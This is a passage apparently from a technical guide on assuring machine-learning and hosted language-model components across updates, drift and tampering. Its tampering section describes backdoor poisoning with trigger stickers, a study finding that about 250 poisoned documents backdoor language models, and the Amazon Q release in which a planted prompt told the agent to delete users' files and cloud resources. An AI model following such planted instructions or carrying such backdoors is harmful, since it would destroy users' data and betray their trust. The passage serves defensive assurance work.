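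Many companies now use hosted models, which run on a supplier's computers. The customer's software sends a request that names a model, and the supplier's software returns an answer. The customer never has a copy of the model, so the supplier can replace it without the customer doing anything.

The truck's manufacturer might use a hosted model to label training pictures, even though it would not let one control the brakes, since the connection could fail. Suppose the supplier updates the model, which then stops labeling people who are mostly hidden behind shelves. The manufacturer's next detector learns to treat those people as background. In the change record, the team notes only that it added more pictures.

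#### Names that stay the same

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine suppliers tell the public about changes to hosted models. All nine offer versioned names of some kind, but only five document a name that refers permanently to one version. Other names are aliases, which the supplier can point at a newer model. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months. An engineer who compared the truck manufacturer's settings from the start and end of that period would have found the same name.

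Eight of the nine suppliers publish a list of changes, but fewer than half use it to record changes in how existing versions behave. None gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests is the one described in the published safety tests. Anthropic comes closest because it names the fixed version it tested, but customers still have to take its word that they are using that version. Six of the nine also have terms that forbid, or could be read to forbid, independent benchmarking.

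One person assigned the scores, though a co-author checked the evidence for them. The survey also covers only what suppliers disclose, and a supplier that discloses little may still keep its models stable.

#### How often hosted models change

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 hosted models from ten suppliers to find out whether models change while keeping the same name. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each model the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible first words of a reply. These probabilities vary a little even when a model hasn't changed, so the team compared averages over successive 24-hour periods and flagged only very large jumps.

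They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per model per year of monitoring. All but three were in models whose weights anyone can download and which several competing companies host. They found none in OpenAI's 19 models. At the average rate, the truck manufacturer should expect roughly one change if it uses one of the monitored models for a year, but the risk depends heavily on the supplier.

Nobody has confirmed the 37 cases. The team asked four suppliers about some of them. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, so a suspected change may not have made the answers noticeably worse. Customers can use the method to decide when to repeat their tests, but not to predict the results.

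Many suppliers do not reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works without them. It looks for inputs where two possible first words are almost exactly tied. Even at the lowest randomness setting, the model's answer to such an input alternates between the two words. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, after which only one of them appears. The customer needs only ordinary answers from the supplier, and the checks cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods of this kind.

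An AI model's behavior can change on its website but not through its API, so monitoring only the API would miss the change. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) compared how strongly xAI's Grok 4 endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science through each. In October 2025, the website's scores ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75, although xAI had announced no new version. The API's average was 24.8 both times. The likely explanation is a change to the website's system prompt, but xAI published no account of one.

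#### The 2023 measurements of ChatGPT

Concern about such changes became widespread in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same programming tasks, and the share of programs that ran without editing dropped from 52% to 10%. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers also fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse.

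The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the paper had confused behaviour with ability. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its programs, and these marks were run as code in the test. The June programs ran more often than the March ones once the marks were removed. Every number in the original prime-number test was prime. GPT-4 had switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime", and it had probably never been able to tell primes from other numbers.

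The drop to 10% occurred between two explicitly different versions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out, although *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites it as a change without a new version. The paper also reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues suspect a silent change, but with 25 prompts and a few runs of each, ordinary randomness explains the result at least as well.

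The criticism is right about ability, but it should not reassure a customer whose software runs the programs automatically. Nine in ten of those programs would have failed in June, whether because of worse reasoning or three extra punctuation marks.

#### Forced retirement

A permanent version name protects a customer only until the supplier shuts that version down. According to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and Anthropic at least 60 days, while notice for a preview model can be as short as two weeks. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose products had to move to a new model roughly every 12 months. Instructions written for the old model may work badly with the new one, so engineers often have to change the model and the instructions together. If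 the results get worse, either change could be the cause.

Kim searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. Two people read a sample of the late changes and classified only 40% as repairs to a product in use and 45% as planned work with no reported failure. Most of the rest just tidied up lists of models.

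Longer notice seems to help. In Kim's analysis, doubling the notice period reduces the odds of a late replacement by about 60%. But the analysis compares only 13 retirements, and the one with the longest notice also required the most rewriting, which may have encouraged people to plan. Late replacements were no less common in software with an extra layer that made it easier to switch between models.

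In about 8% of the genuine replacements, the failure had been hard to notice because the software hid the error from its users. After one application for identifying dog breeds lost its model, it labeled every dog a golden retriever. Programmers also seem to have done little testing of the replacements. Fewer than 5% of their descriptions mention an evaluation or regression tests, though some programmers may have run tests without saying so.

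Such tests would have been worthwhile even if the new model had been better overall. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared successive OpenAI models from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions, asking each question 50 times to separate real changes from random variation. In upgrades that raised the total score by up to 7.3 percentage points, the newer model did reliably worse on up to 8.3% of the questions. These negative flips are unlikely to be due to chance, and customers can't avoid them by keeping the old model if it is about to be withdrawn.

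### Drift and the cost of not updating

Drift requires no action by the manufacturer or any of its suppliers. Suppose the truck's detector misses 2% of people by day and 20% under the dim lights that the warehouse uses at night. Only 5% of the people in the test pictures were there at night, so the overall miss rate in the test was:

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

The warehouse then adds a night shift, and 40% of the people the truck meets are there at night. The miss rate becomes:

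0.60 × 2% + 0.40 × 20% = 9.2%

The manager who added the shift thought of it as a staffing decision, so nobody filed a change request for the detector.

Epic, a US supplier of medical records software, offers a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts rose by 43% as the pandemic began, while the number of patients fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore rose to 2.2 times their previous level (1.43 / 0.65). The patients had changed, because hospitals had postponed routine treatment and were admitting people with a new disease.

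The remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified, and the increase alone does not prove that the model had become less accurate. But staff can't respond properly to an alarm that keeps going off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. Leaving the approved model running unchanged was no longer safe, but switching it off also removed any correct warnings it would have given.

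The same is true of a manufacturer who refuses to touch an approved detector. Suppose a new version, trained on more night pictures, should miss 2% of people by day and 5% at night. There is some chance, p, that it has a fault that the checks fail to find, in which case it will miss 15% of people at any hour. The manufacturer can compare the expected miss rates:

| | Keep the old detector | Install the new one | Installing is better if |
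|---|---|---|---|
| Before the night shift | 2.9% | 2.15% + 12.85% × p | p is below about 6% |
| After the night shift | 9.2% | 3.2% + 11.8% × p | p is below about 51% |

Before the night shift, a cautious manufacturer with weak tests could reasonably keep the old detector. After it, the new detector would be better on average even if it had a nearly 50% chance of a hidden fault. The manufacturer should still check the new version before installing it, because checks would lower p, the chance of a hidden fault, and might show that it breaks a specific safety limit. But under a rule that counts only updates as risky, the manufacturer would keep the old detector both before and after the night shift.

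Refusing updates can also damage security integrity. If the maker finds a flaw that lets an intruder take control of the camera's software, the unmodified camera remains open to attack, and it becomes an easier target once the maker publishes the fix.

### Tampering

An attacker deliberately makes changes that bypass assessment. If the truck has a learned component, the attacker may be able to change how that component behaves without breaking into the truck, because its behaviour also depends on material the manufacturer collects from elsewhere.

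The most distinctive way to bypass assessment is through retraining data. Suppose the manufacturer collects pictures from its customers' warehouses, and someone contributes pictures of people with a small yellow sticker on their jackets, all labelled as empty floor. The detector may learn to ignore anyone who wears the sticker. This is a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, such as the sunglasses in the IET's example. The detector would find everyone else as reliably as before, so it would pass every test that contained no stickers, and the manufacturer's own staff would approve and install it.

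Attackers can also get in through a downloaded model. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so engineers often fine-tune one that someone else has published. If the original contains a backdoor, the fine-tuned version may contain it too. Some model files can also contain instructions that a computer runs as soon as it opens the file, which gives an attacker access to the manufacturer's computers before the model has processed any images.

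Finally, an attacker can use the update channel, which delivers new versions to every truck. The channel is meant to make the trucks' software easy to change, and it makes this just as easy for an attacker.

#### How much poisoned data an attack needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a small number of bad examples loses its effect in a large enough collection. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed in documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by random words, to try to make the models produce gibberish whenever they encountered the phrase.

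The attack worked on all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but not reliably with 100. The largest model had more than 20 times as much training text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's text. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the total. The team found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

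If the same held for the truck, an attacker would need no more pictures with stickers to succeed when the training set grew from 100,000 pictures to a million. Whether it does is unknown, because the experiments used language models, not image detectors. The planted behaviour in the main experiments was also deliberately simple. The team did not establish that equally few documents would be enough for much larger models, or for subtler behaviour such as writing insecure code. A real attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data and past any filters the company uses, which the researchers did not have to do.

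#### A poisoned update from Amazon

In July 2025, an attacker got malicious instructions into an official release of Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers. According to a security bulletin from Amazon Web Services, the system for building new versions used an access token with more permissions than necessary. The attacker obtained the token and used it to add material to the public code of the assistant's extension for a popular code editor. The build system then automatically included this material in version 1.84.

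The addition was mainly a plain-English prompt instructing the AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. It passed every check between the public code and the customers' computers. The attack did no known damage because, according to Amazon, a mistake in the attacker's code prevented it from running. Amazon replaced the release with a clean one.

People with legitimate access can tamper too. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which a changed system prompt reached users of Grok on the social network X. xAI or its staff blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. All three would have looked much the same to users.

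#### Signatures and inventories

Model signing is meant to reveal whether anyone has altered a model on its way to the user. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published version 1.0 of a common method in April 2025. On the truck, signing would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer's program computes a hash of each file. This is a short code that changes if even one weight does.
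2. The manufacturer lists the hashes and signs the list with a secret key.
3. Before the truck loads a new detector, its software computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.
4. It also checks the signature with a matching public key, and refuses the detector if anything differs.

A signature check protects against someone who replaces the detector on a download server without having the secret key. But a valid signature shows only that the holder of the key signed these files. A detector that had learned to ignore yellow stickers would still have a valid signature, because the poisoning happened before anyone signed it. A signature from Amazon would not have stopped version 1.84 either, because the company's own build system produced the release. An old detector with a known fault still has a valid signature, so the truck also needs to check that it is loading the current version.

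The signature covers only the files on the list. If the list includes the weights but not the program that shrinks the images, anyone can halve the detector's range by changing that program, without invalidating the signature.

An inventory of a product's parts and their origins, which engineers call a bill of materials, helps with some of what signing leaves out. For a learned component, it lists the training data, any downloaded starting model and the software libraries. An inventory can't detect poisoning, but it makes it possible to act once someone has found it. If the manufacturer learns that one customer's pictures were malicious, it can look up which detectors were trained on them and which trucks run those detectors, instead of having to suspect the whole fleet.

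For hosted models, a customer can usually do neither, because it has no file to check and no list of parts. Abraham and Bucknall found one exception, the hosting company Replicate, which identifies each version by a hash of its contents. A customer can record the hash during testing and request the same version later. The problem therefore has a practical solution when a company is willing to identify its models this precisely. Elsewhere, the customer has to trust that the supplier's name for the model still refers to the same version, or keep testing the answers.

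## What test evidence still counts after a change

Repeating every test after every change is expensive, and some evidence, such as a year of service without an accident, can't be reproduced on demand. Engineers therefore want to keep relying on as many old results as they can justify.

Suppose the truck with the old detector has met people 6,000 times and slowed in time each time. The detector gets dozens of images per encounter, so it can miss the person in one image in twenty and the truck will still almost always slow in time. The manufacturer then retrains the detector. The new version may be as good as the old one or better, but all 6,000 results came from the old version. They count as evidence about the new one only if someone can explain why they should still apply.

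### The modification procedure in IEC 61508

For conventional software, that reason comes from analysing what the change can affect. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), an industry group's guide for assessors, sets out what the standard expects. In outline:

1. Somebody requests the modification and states its scope, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. Nobody starts work until the request has approval.
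2. Engineers carry out an impact analysis. They identify the software that the change could affect, the documents that need updating and the checks that need repeating.
3. If the change affects functional safety, the work returns to an appropriate earlier phase of development.
4. The engineers plan the work, which includes naming competent staff, specifying the change in detail and deciding how much to test.
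5. They make the change, verify the changed and affected parts again, validate the system again, and run regression tests.
6. They record all of this, including the analysis and the test results.

In the earlier example, engineers change the speed controller's slowing distance from six metres to eight. If the controller has 400 tests and the analysis finds that the change can affect only 12 of them, the other 388 results still count. The engineers don't have to repeat those tests because they know why the change can't alter the outcomes.

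The IET asks for the same analysis when a system contains AI. A retrained detector is no harder to request and approve than other software. The engineers can also list the other software it might affect, such as the speed controller and any program that reads the truck's logs. They have difficulty deciding which of the detector's own test results they can keep, because retraining may have altered every weight, and no chain of links connects a weight to a test about crouching people.

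Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues, in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, call traceability information and relevant documentation the most important things to have in place. Without this material, they write, a change impact analysis is "extremely difficult and costly". In the railway signalling and industrial plants they wrote about, engineers can create missing traceability links by studying the code, but they could not create them by studying the detector's weights. The standard requires an impact analysis but doesn't explain how to do one.

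Explaining the original fault is also harder. *So What's an Impact Analysis?*, from the certification company exida, advises engineers to keep asking why a problem happened until they reach its root cause. A programmer can find the line where somebody typed the wrong distance. The detector's engineers may suspect that it misses crouching people because it was trained on too few pictures of them, but can test this only by retraining it, which creates another version to assess.

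Correcting a typing mistake takes a programmer back to the coding phase, but adding two thousand training pictures to a detector takes the work back almost to the beginning, because the training pictures serve as the detector's specification.

From the impact analysis, the engineers can safely conclude only that retraining could affect everything the detector does. They can still continue the procedure, because a computer can rerun all the recorded tests overnight. But the analysis no longer justifies keeping old results, so the claim depends on how much they can retest.

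### How many tests a claim needs

A demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to act, such as one encounter between the truck and a person. Let p be the probability that the function fails on a demand. The probability that it passes n independent tests in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95% confidence that p is below some limit, n has to be so large that a function exactly at the limit would pass all the tests no more than 5% of the time:

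(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top of this fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small p the bottom is close to −p. Therefore:

n ≈ 3/p

| Claimed limit on p | Tests needed by the rule 3/p | Exact number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 29,956 |

The old detector's 6,000 encounters without a failure support an upper limit of 3/6,000, or 0.0005, on its probability of failure per encounter. For functions that act continuously, the same rule works with hours of operation in place of encounters.

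These numbers apply only if no test fails. With one failure, claiming a failure probability of 0.001 requires about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000. But engineers who find a dangerous failure normally correct it, which creates a new version and resets the test count to zero.

The rule depends on several assumptions, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider very demanding:

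- **Independent tests.** Ten encounters with the same worker in the same spot tell the engineers much less than ten in different parts of the warehouse.
- **Realistic demands.** Each kind of encounter has to appear in the tests as often as it does at work. Driving the truck around at random does not achieve this.
- **Correct judgements.** Somebody has to know whether the truck should have slowed.
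- **A fixed system.** All the tests have to be of the version that the claim is about.

Retraining breaks the last assumption, and it can undermine the first if engineers keep using the same recorded encounters. Suppose they train 20 versions, each of which fails on one demand in 1,000, and release one that passes all 3,000 recorded tests. Each version has a 5% chance of passing. If the versions fail on different demands, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The engineers would believe with 95% confidence that the released version fails less than once in 1,000 demands, when it is no better than the others and passed by luck. Adding failed tests to the training pictures also makes a pass weaker evidence, because the detector is then tested on cases it was trained on. The engineers can avoid both problems by reserving a fresh set of encounters for testing the final version.

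Retraining does not make the demands less realistic. A new night shift does, even if the detector stays the same.

### Carrying old results over to a new version

The manufacturer can still use the old results if it measures how differently the two versions behave. Whenever the new version fails on a demand, the old version either failed on it too or succeeded. Demands on which both fail can't be more common than demands on which the old version fails. Demands on which only the new version fails are negative flips. So if p_old and p_new are the two failure probabilities, and NFR is the negative flip rate:

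p_new ≤ p_old + NFR

A negative flip also requires the two versions to do different things. If D is the share of demands on which they disagree, then NFR ≤ D, and:

p_new ≤ p_old + D

The advantage of D is that nobody has to know which version is right. A computer on the truck can run both versions on the same images and record every case where only one of them would slow the truck.

Suppose the truck's target is a failure probability below 0.001. The old version's limit is 0.0005, which leaves 0.0005 for disagreement. By the rule above, the manufacturer needs about 6,000 demands (3/0.0005) without a single disagreement.

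#### How confident the total is

Adding the two limits guarantees only about 90% confidence in the total, because each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be almost 10%. For 95% confidence in the total, the manufacturer could require 97.5% for each limit, which changes the 3 in the rule to 3.7. If the old limit of 0.0005 already meets that standard, the manufacturer needs about 7,400 comparisons.

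A manufacturer that still has the original test records can do better by treating both sets of results as one test. Suppose that p_old and D add up to 0.001 or more, so the claim is unsupported. The chance of seeing 6,000 old tests without a failure and then 6,000 separate comparisons without a disagreement is at most about:

e^(−6,000 × p_old) × e^(−6,000 × D) = e^(−6,000 × (p_old + D)) ≤ e^(−6)

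This is 0.25%, so the evidence is much stronger than the 90% suggests. By the same calculation, 3,000 of each would be enough for 95%. The figure of 6,000 comparisons is for a manufacturer that knows only the old limit, perhaps from a certificate.

Neither calculation needs fewer encounters than starting afresh, since 3,000 new tests with no failures would support the target without any evidence from the old version. The comparison does save the work of judging every encounter.

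#### When the versions disagree

Retrained models rarely agree on everything. The two detectors compared earlier disagreed on 410 of 10,000 images. Disagreements over whole encounters should be less common, but 6,000 encounters in a row without one seems unlikely.

The manufacturer can then have people review only the disagreements. If the versions disagree on 60 encounters out of 6,000, reviewers watch 60 recordings. Perhaps in 50 of them the old version slowed for a hanging coat, and in the other 10 the new version found a person whom the old one missed. None of these is a negative flip, so the NFR is below 0.0005 and the claim still holds. A single negative flip would raise the limit on the NFR to about 0.0008 and the total to 0.0013, which misses the target.

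The manufacturer also has to count demands correctly. An encounter counts only if a person was there, which the truck's data can't establish for certain. The manufacturer can instead count the times the old version slowed, because a negative flip can happen only where the old version succeeded. But if one slowdown in five was for a coat, it needs 7,500 slowdowns to get 6,000 real encounters. People can estimate the share of coats by checking a sample.

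#### What a comparison can miss

Rare demands may not turn up. If one encounter in 10,000 is with somebody lying on the floor, there is a 55% chance that 6,000 encounters include none. The new version could then ignore everyone lying on the floor and still match the old one in every encounter. The overall limit would still hold, because such encounters add only 0.0001 to the failure probability, but a collapsed worker would be in danger. The manufacturer therefore has to stage these cases and report them separately.

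The comparison also tests the new version only in situations that the old version led to. If the new version had slowed the truck half a second later, the truck would have been closer to the worker, the next image would have looked different, and the worker might have jumped aside, but the recording contains none of this. The comparison is valid as long as both versions issue identical commands, because the truck would have followed the same path under either. Once the commands differ, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened under the new version. Engineers should therefore compare every output that affects the truck's movement, including how hard it brakes, and use simulation or track tests to find out what happens after the outputs differ.

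### Regression tests for language models

Recordings go out of date even faster for language models that hold conversations or carry out long tasks. Once a new version gives a different reply, the user's next message in the recording may no longer make sense, so engineers usually have to rerun the whole task with the new version.

Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same version can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. If a model passes a case 90% of the time, the chance of a pass followed by a failure is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. In a suite of 500 such cases, running the same model twice would produce about 45 apparent negative flips. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by running every case 20 times and investigating only those with 14 passes or fewer. An unchanged model would then cause about six false alarms, but each version would need 10,000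 runs.

#### Graders that change

Free-text responses are also hard to judge, because a question can have many acceptable answers. Engineers often use a second language model to grade the responses, and that model can change too.

In this invented example, the grader passes some share of the good answers and also lets through some of the bad ones:

| | Good answers | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Score |
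|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| Same model, stricter grader | 80% | 80% | 10% | 66% |
| Worse model, more lenient grader | 70% | 98% | 30% | 78% |

The stricter grader makes an unchanged model look 10 points worse. The lenient one makes a real loss of 10 points look like a small improvement. To separate changes in the grader from changes in the model, engineers can store the old model's answers and have the new grader mark them again. They can also keep some answers that people have graded and check that the grader's marks still match theirs. If the grader runs on a supplier's computers, they should do this before every comparison.

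#### Testing by groups of similar cases

One failed case may be chance, and an overall score can hide a loss in one kind of task. A compromise is to group similar tests and look for groups that got worse. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) automated this in *CASPER* for an AI agent that fixes software bugs. They gave the agent 500 real bug reports from 12 projects and studied four changes, two to its model and two to its instructions.

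| Change | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting finished work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for giving commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the changes raised the overall score, and all three made some groups worse.

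The method works as follows:

1. The old version attempts every bug, and a program records how it worked, such as how much of its effort went into testing and whether it kept editing the same file.
2. A search program sorts the bugs into groups of 5 to 19. It looks for bugs that the agent approached in a similar way and that it nearly always fixed or nearly always failed to fix.
3. The new version attempts between one and four bugs from each group.
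4. A statistical model uses the results to rank the groups, with those most likely to have got worse at the top.

Engineers who work down this list should find the damaged groups sooner than by checking at random. On Muse and colleagues' measure, the improvement over random order ranged from 8% to 49% and was usually larger when the new version attempted more bugs. The predictions were weakest for the Claude upgrade, the change most like an ordinary update, where the method identified only about two-thirds of the groups that had got worse.

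The number of damaged groups may be overstated, because a group counted as worse if even one more bug went unfixed. The search also created groups in which the old version had fixed nearly everything, so they had far more room to get worse than to improve. Some of these would get worse by chance even if nothing had changed. Testing four bugs from each of the 52 groups reduces the amount of testing only modestly, since that is already 208 of the 500 bugs.

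For a safety function, I would be wrong to skip the rest.

 Engineers should run the whole suite and use the groups to see where a new version has got worse.

Groups this small also can't support a strong claim. By the exact form of the rule above, a perfect score on 19 cases supports only the claim that the failure probability is below 15%, and a perfect score on five supports only a bound of 45%. If the truck's risk assessment requires the detector to find at least 90% of crouching people, the detector has to pass at least 29 independent tests with crouching people, without a failure.

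### Whether testing can support high integrity

The amount of testing needed becomes impractical when failures have to be very rare. Two papers from 1993 made this argument about conventional software: Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

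According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a system has run for n hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about one half. To see why, let λ be the failure rate per hour and treat every value of λ as equally plausible beforehand. The chance is then:

∫e^(−2nλ)dλ / ∫e^(−nλ)dλ = (1/2n) / (1/n) = 1/2

Butler and Finelli added that running several separately written programs side by side doesn't avoid the problem, because engineers would need just as much testing to show that the programs fail independently.

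Bloomfield and Rushby apply the argument to AI. An airliner's critical systems must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours. A billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

The truck's targets are lower but still hard to reach. To show by testing alone that the stop function meets even the highest failure rate SIL 2 allows, the manufacturer would need three million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take a fleet of 50 trucks 15 years. If the manufacturer replaces the detector every 12 weeks, each version gets about 46,000 hours of use. Even without a dangerous failure, those hours can support only the claim that the rate is below 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is more than six times the highest rate SIL 1 allows.

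#### Adding other evidence

One reply is that many functions have modest reliability targets. A few thousand good tests can support a claim of a 0.001 failure probability, although Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even this takes great care.

For higher targets, engineers can combine testing with what they know about the design. Conservative Bayesian inference starts with a limited statement of belief and assumes the worst case consistent with it. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers are 95% confident, from their analysis of the design, that a system contains no faults. After n hours without a failure, they can expect another 10n hours without one.

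Almost all the confidence in this example comes from the analysis. Before anybody ran a test, the chance of another 10n hours without a failure was at least 95%. After the tests, it is at least 96%, even if the remaining 5% of belief goes to whatever failure rate most damages the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such analysis infeasible for learned components. It would also be absurd to claim with 95% confidence that the truck's detector has no faults, since it is known to miss some people.

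#### Using evidence from earlier versions

A more plausible starting assumption is that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes earlier work on this situation, in which one system replaces another in the same environment. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites studies of upgrades to older safety systems and of experience with similar earlier systems.

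A simple version for the truck shows how much this can help. Let c be the engineers' confidence, before testing, that the new version fails on no more than 0.0005 of demands. The worst case consistent with this is that the version fails on exactly 0.0005 of demands if they are right, and on exactly 0.001 if they are wrong. (A higher rate would be easier to discover.) After n tests without a failure, the odds that the version meets its target of 0.001 are at least:

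c / (1 − c) × (0.9995 / 0.999)ⁿ

For 95% confidence, the odds have to reach 19 to 1.

| Confidence before testing | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5,900 |
| 80% | 3,100 |
| 90% | 1,500 |

The ordinary rule needs 3,000 tests, so the earlier version's record saves work only if the engineers begin with more than about 80% confidence. The comparison is inexact because the ordinary rule limits how often a bad version would pass, whereas the Bayesian result is how confident the engineers should be that this version is good.

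The argument then depends on whether they can justify c. A record of successful updates provides limited support. If the last 20 updates were all no worse than the versions they replaced, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of a bad update is below 14%. Even that assumes the next update resembles the previous 20, which is doubtful if the manufacturer has just switched to a different kind of model.

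These methods can also account for doubt about whether the tests are independent. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, shows how an assessor can include this doubt in the calculation and find out whether it matters.

#### Building up evidence in service

Engineers can also gather evidence in stages over a system's lifetime, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A small first fleet needs evidence only for its first year of operation, perhaps 100,000 hours. Combined with strong analysis, 10,000 hours of testing can provide this. A successful first year then supports a larger fleet in the second, and so on. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulated experience, though according to Bloomfield and Rushby he accepts it when engineers have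 good grounds for confidence at the start. He also points out that the earliest users bear more risk.

Bootstrapping assumes that the future will resemble the past, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that software updates can undermine this assumption. After a detector is retrained, bootstrapping has to start again unless the manufacturer can connect the new version to the old one, for example by measuring how often they disagree.

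Repairing known faults can still be worthwhile, even if it makes earlier test statistics count for less. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. They call the model's assumptions plausible, but they were discussing aircraft. The truck's manufacturer can't assume the same benefit from retraining without measuring the negative flips.

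## Recording versions, releasing in stages and going back

Comparing two versions of a detector is useful only if the engineers know exactly which versions they compared. Engineers keep track of versions through configuration management. They give a version number to everything that affects a system's behaviour, change nothing without approval, record which versions run on which machines, and check that the machines match the record. An approved set of versions is called a baseline.

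The IET's main answer to the complexity that AI adds is for engineers to control hardware, software, data, the development of the AI algorithm, communications, operating systems, outside code and AI tools, so that they can trace each one to the function it serves. They can only partly do this for a learned component, because nobody can trace a single weight to a single function. But they can keep a copy of the weights without understanding them. If a new detector turns out badly, the manufacturer can reinstall the old file and get exactly the old detector back.

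### What a baseline has to hold

Adelard writes that configuration control for AI need not differ much from the usual kind. It should cover the training and test data, the algorithm, the training process, the final model and anything else that may affect behaviour. In more detail, that means:

| Item | Why it belongs in the baseline |
|---|---|
| Training data, test data and labels | A new labelling rule, such as whether a visible arm counts as a person, teaches the detector something different |
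| Training code and random seeds | Even the order of the training data can change the model significantly, according to Adelard |
| Weights | Repeating the training may not reproduce them |
| Numerical precision | Rounding the weights to suit a small computer can push a score below the threshold |
| Thresholds | A setting that suits one detector may not suit the next |
| Prompts | One line of instructions can change a language model's answers |
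| Retrieval index | This is the searchable store of documents from which some language models take their facts |
| Tool definitions | These tell a language model which other programs it can use, and how |
| Serving software | The program that shrinks the images can halve the detector's range |
| Test suite | Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same tests |

The manufacturer has to record the numerical precision of the detector's weights, which is easy to overlook, and run its tests at the precision the truck uses. Suppose a crouching worker gets a score of 0.603 on the computer used for training. The truck's computer stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, so her score there is 0.598. With the threshold at 0.6, the truck's detector misses a worker it detected in the laboratory.

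Many products built on language models have prompts, a retrieval index and tools, none of which the truck has. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing strategy from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, treats prompts as specifications of behaviour. It recommends keeping them under version control and testing them again whenever the model changes.

### One change traced through the baseline

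Suppose the manufacturer adds 2,000 pictures of crouching people and retrains the detector. Its records for the old and new releases might look like this:

| Item | Release 14 | Release 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and labels | Set 7 (100,000 pictures) | Set 8 (set 7 plus 2,000 pictures) |
| Training code and seed | Version 3.2, seed 41 | Same |
| Image library | Version 4.8 | Same |
| Weights | File 9c1e | File e07b |
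| Precision on the truck | 8-bit | Same |
| Detection threshold | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Image-shrinking program | Version 2.4 | Same |
| Camera's internal software | Version 5.1 | Same |
| Speed controller | Version 6.0, slows at 6 metres | Same |
| Test suite | Suite 11 | Suite 12 (suite 11 plus 300 encounters with crouching people) |
| Installed on | Trucks 3 to 50 | Trucks 1 and 2 |

In the first draft of release 15, the image library was version 4.9. Nobody had asked for that change, but the training computer had updated automatically overnight. The engineer who compared the two columns restored version 4.8 and trained the detector again, so that the library could not cause any difference between the releases.

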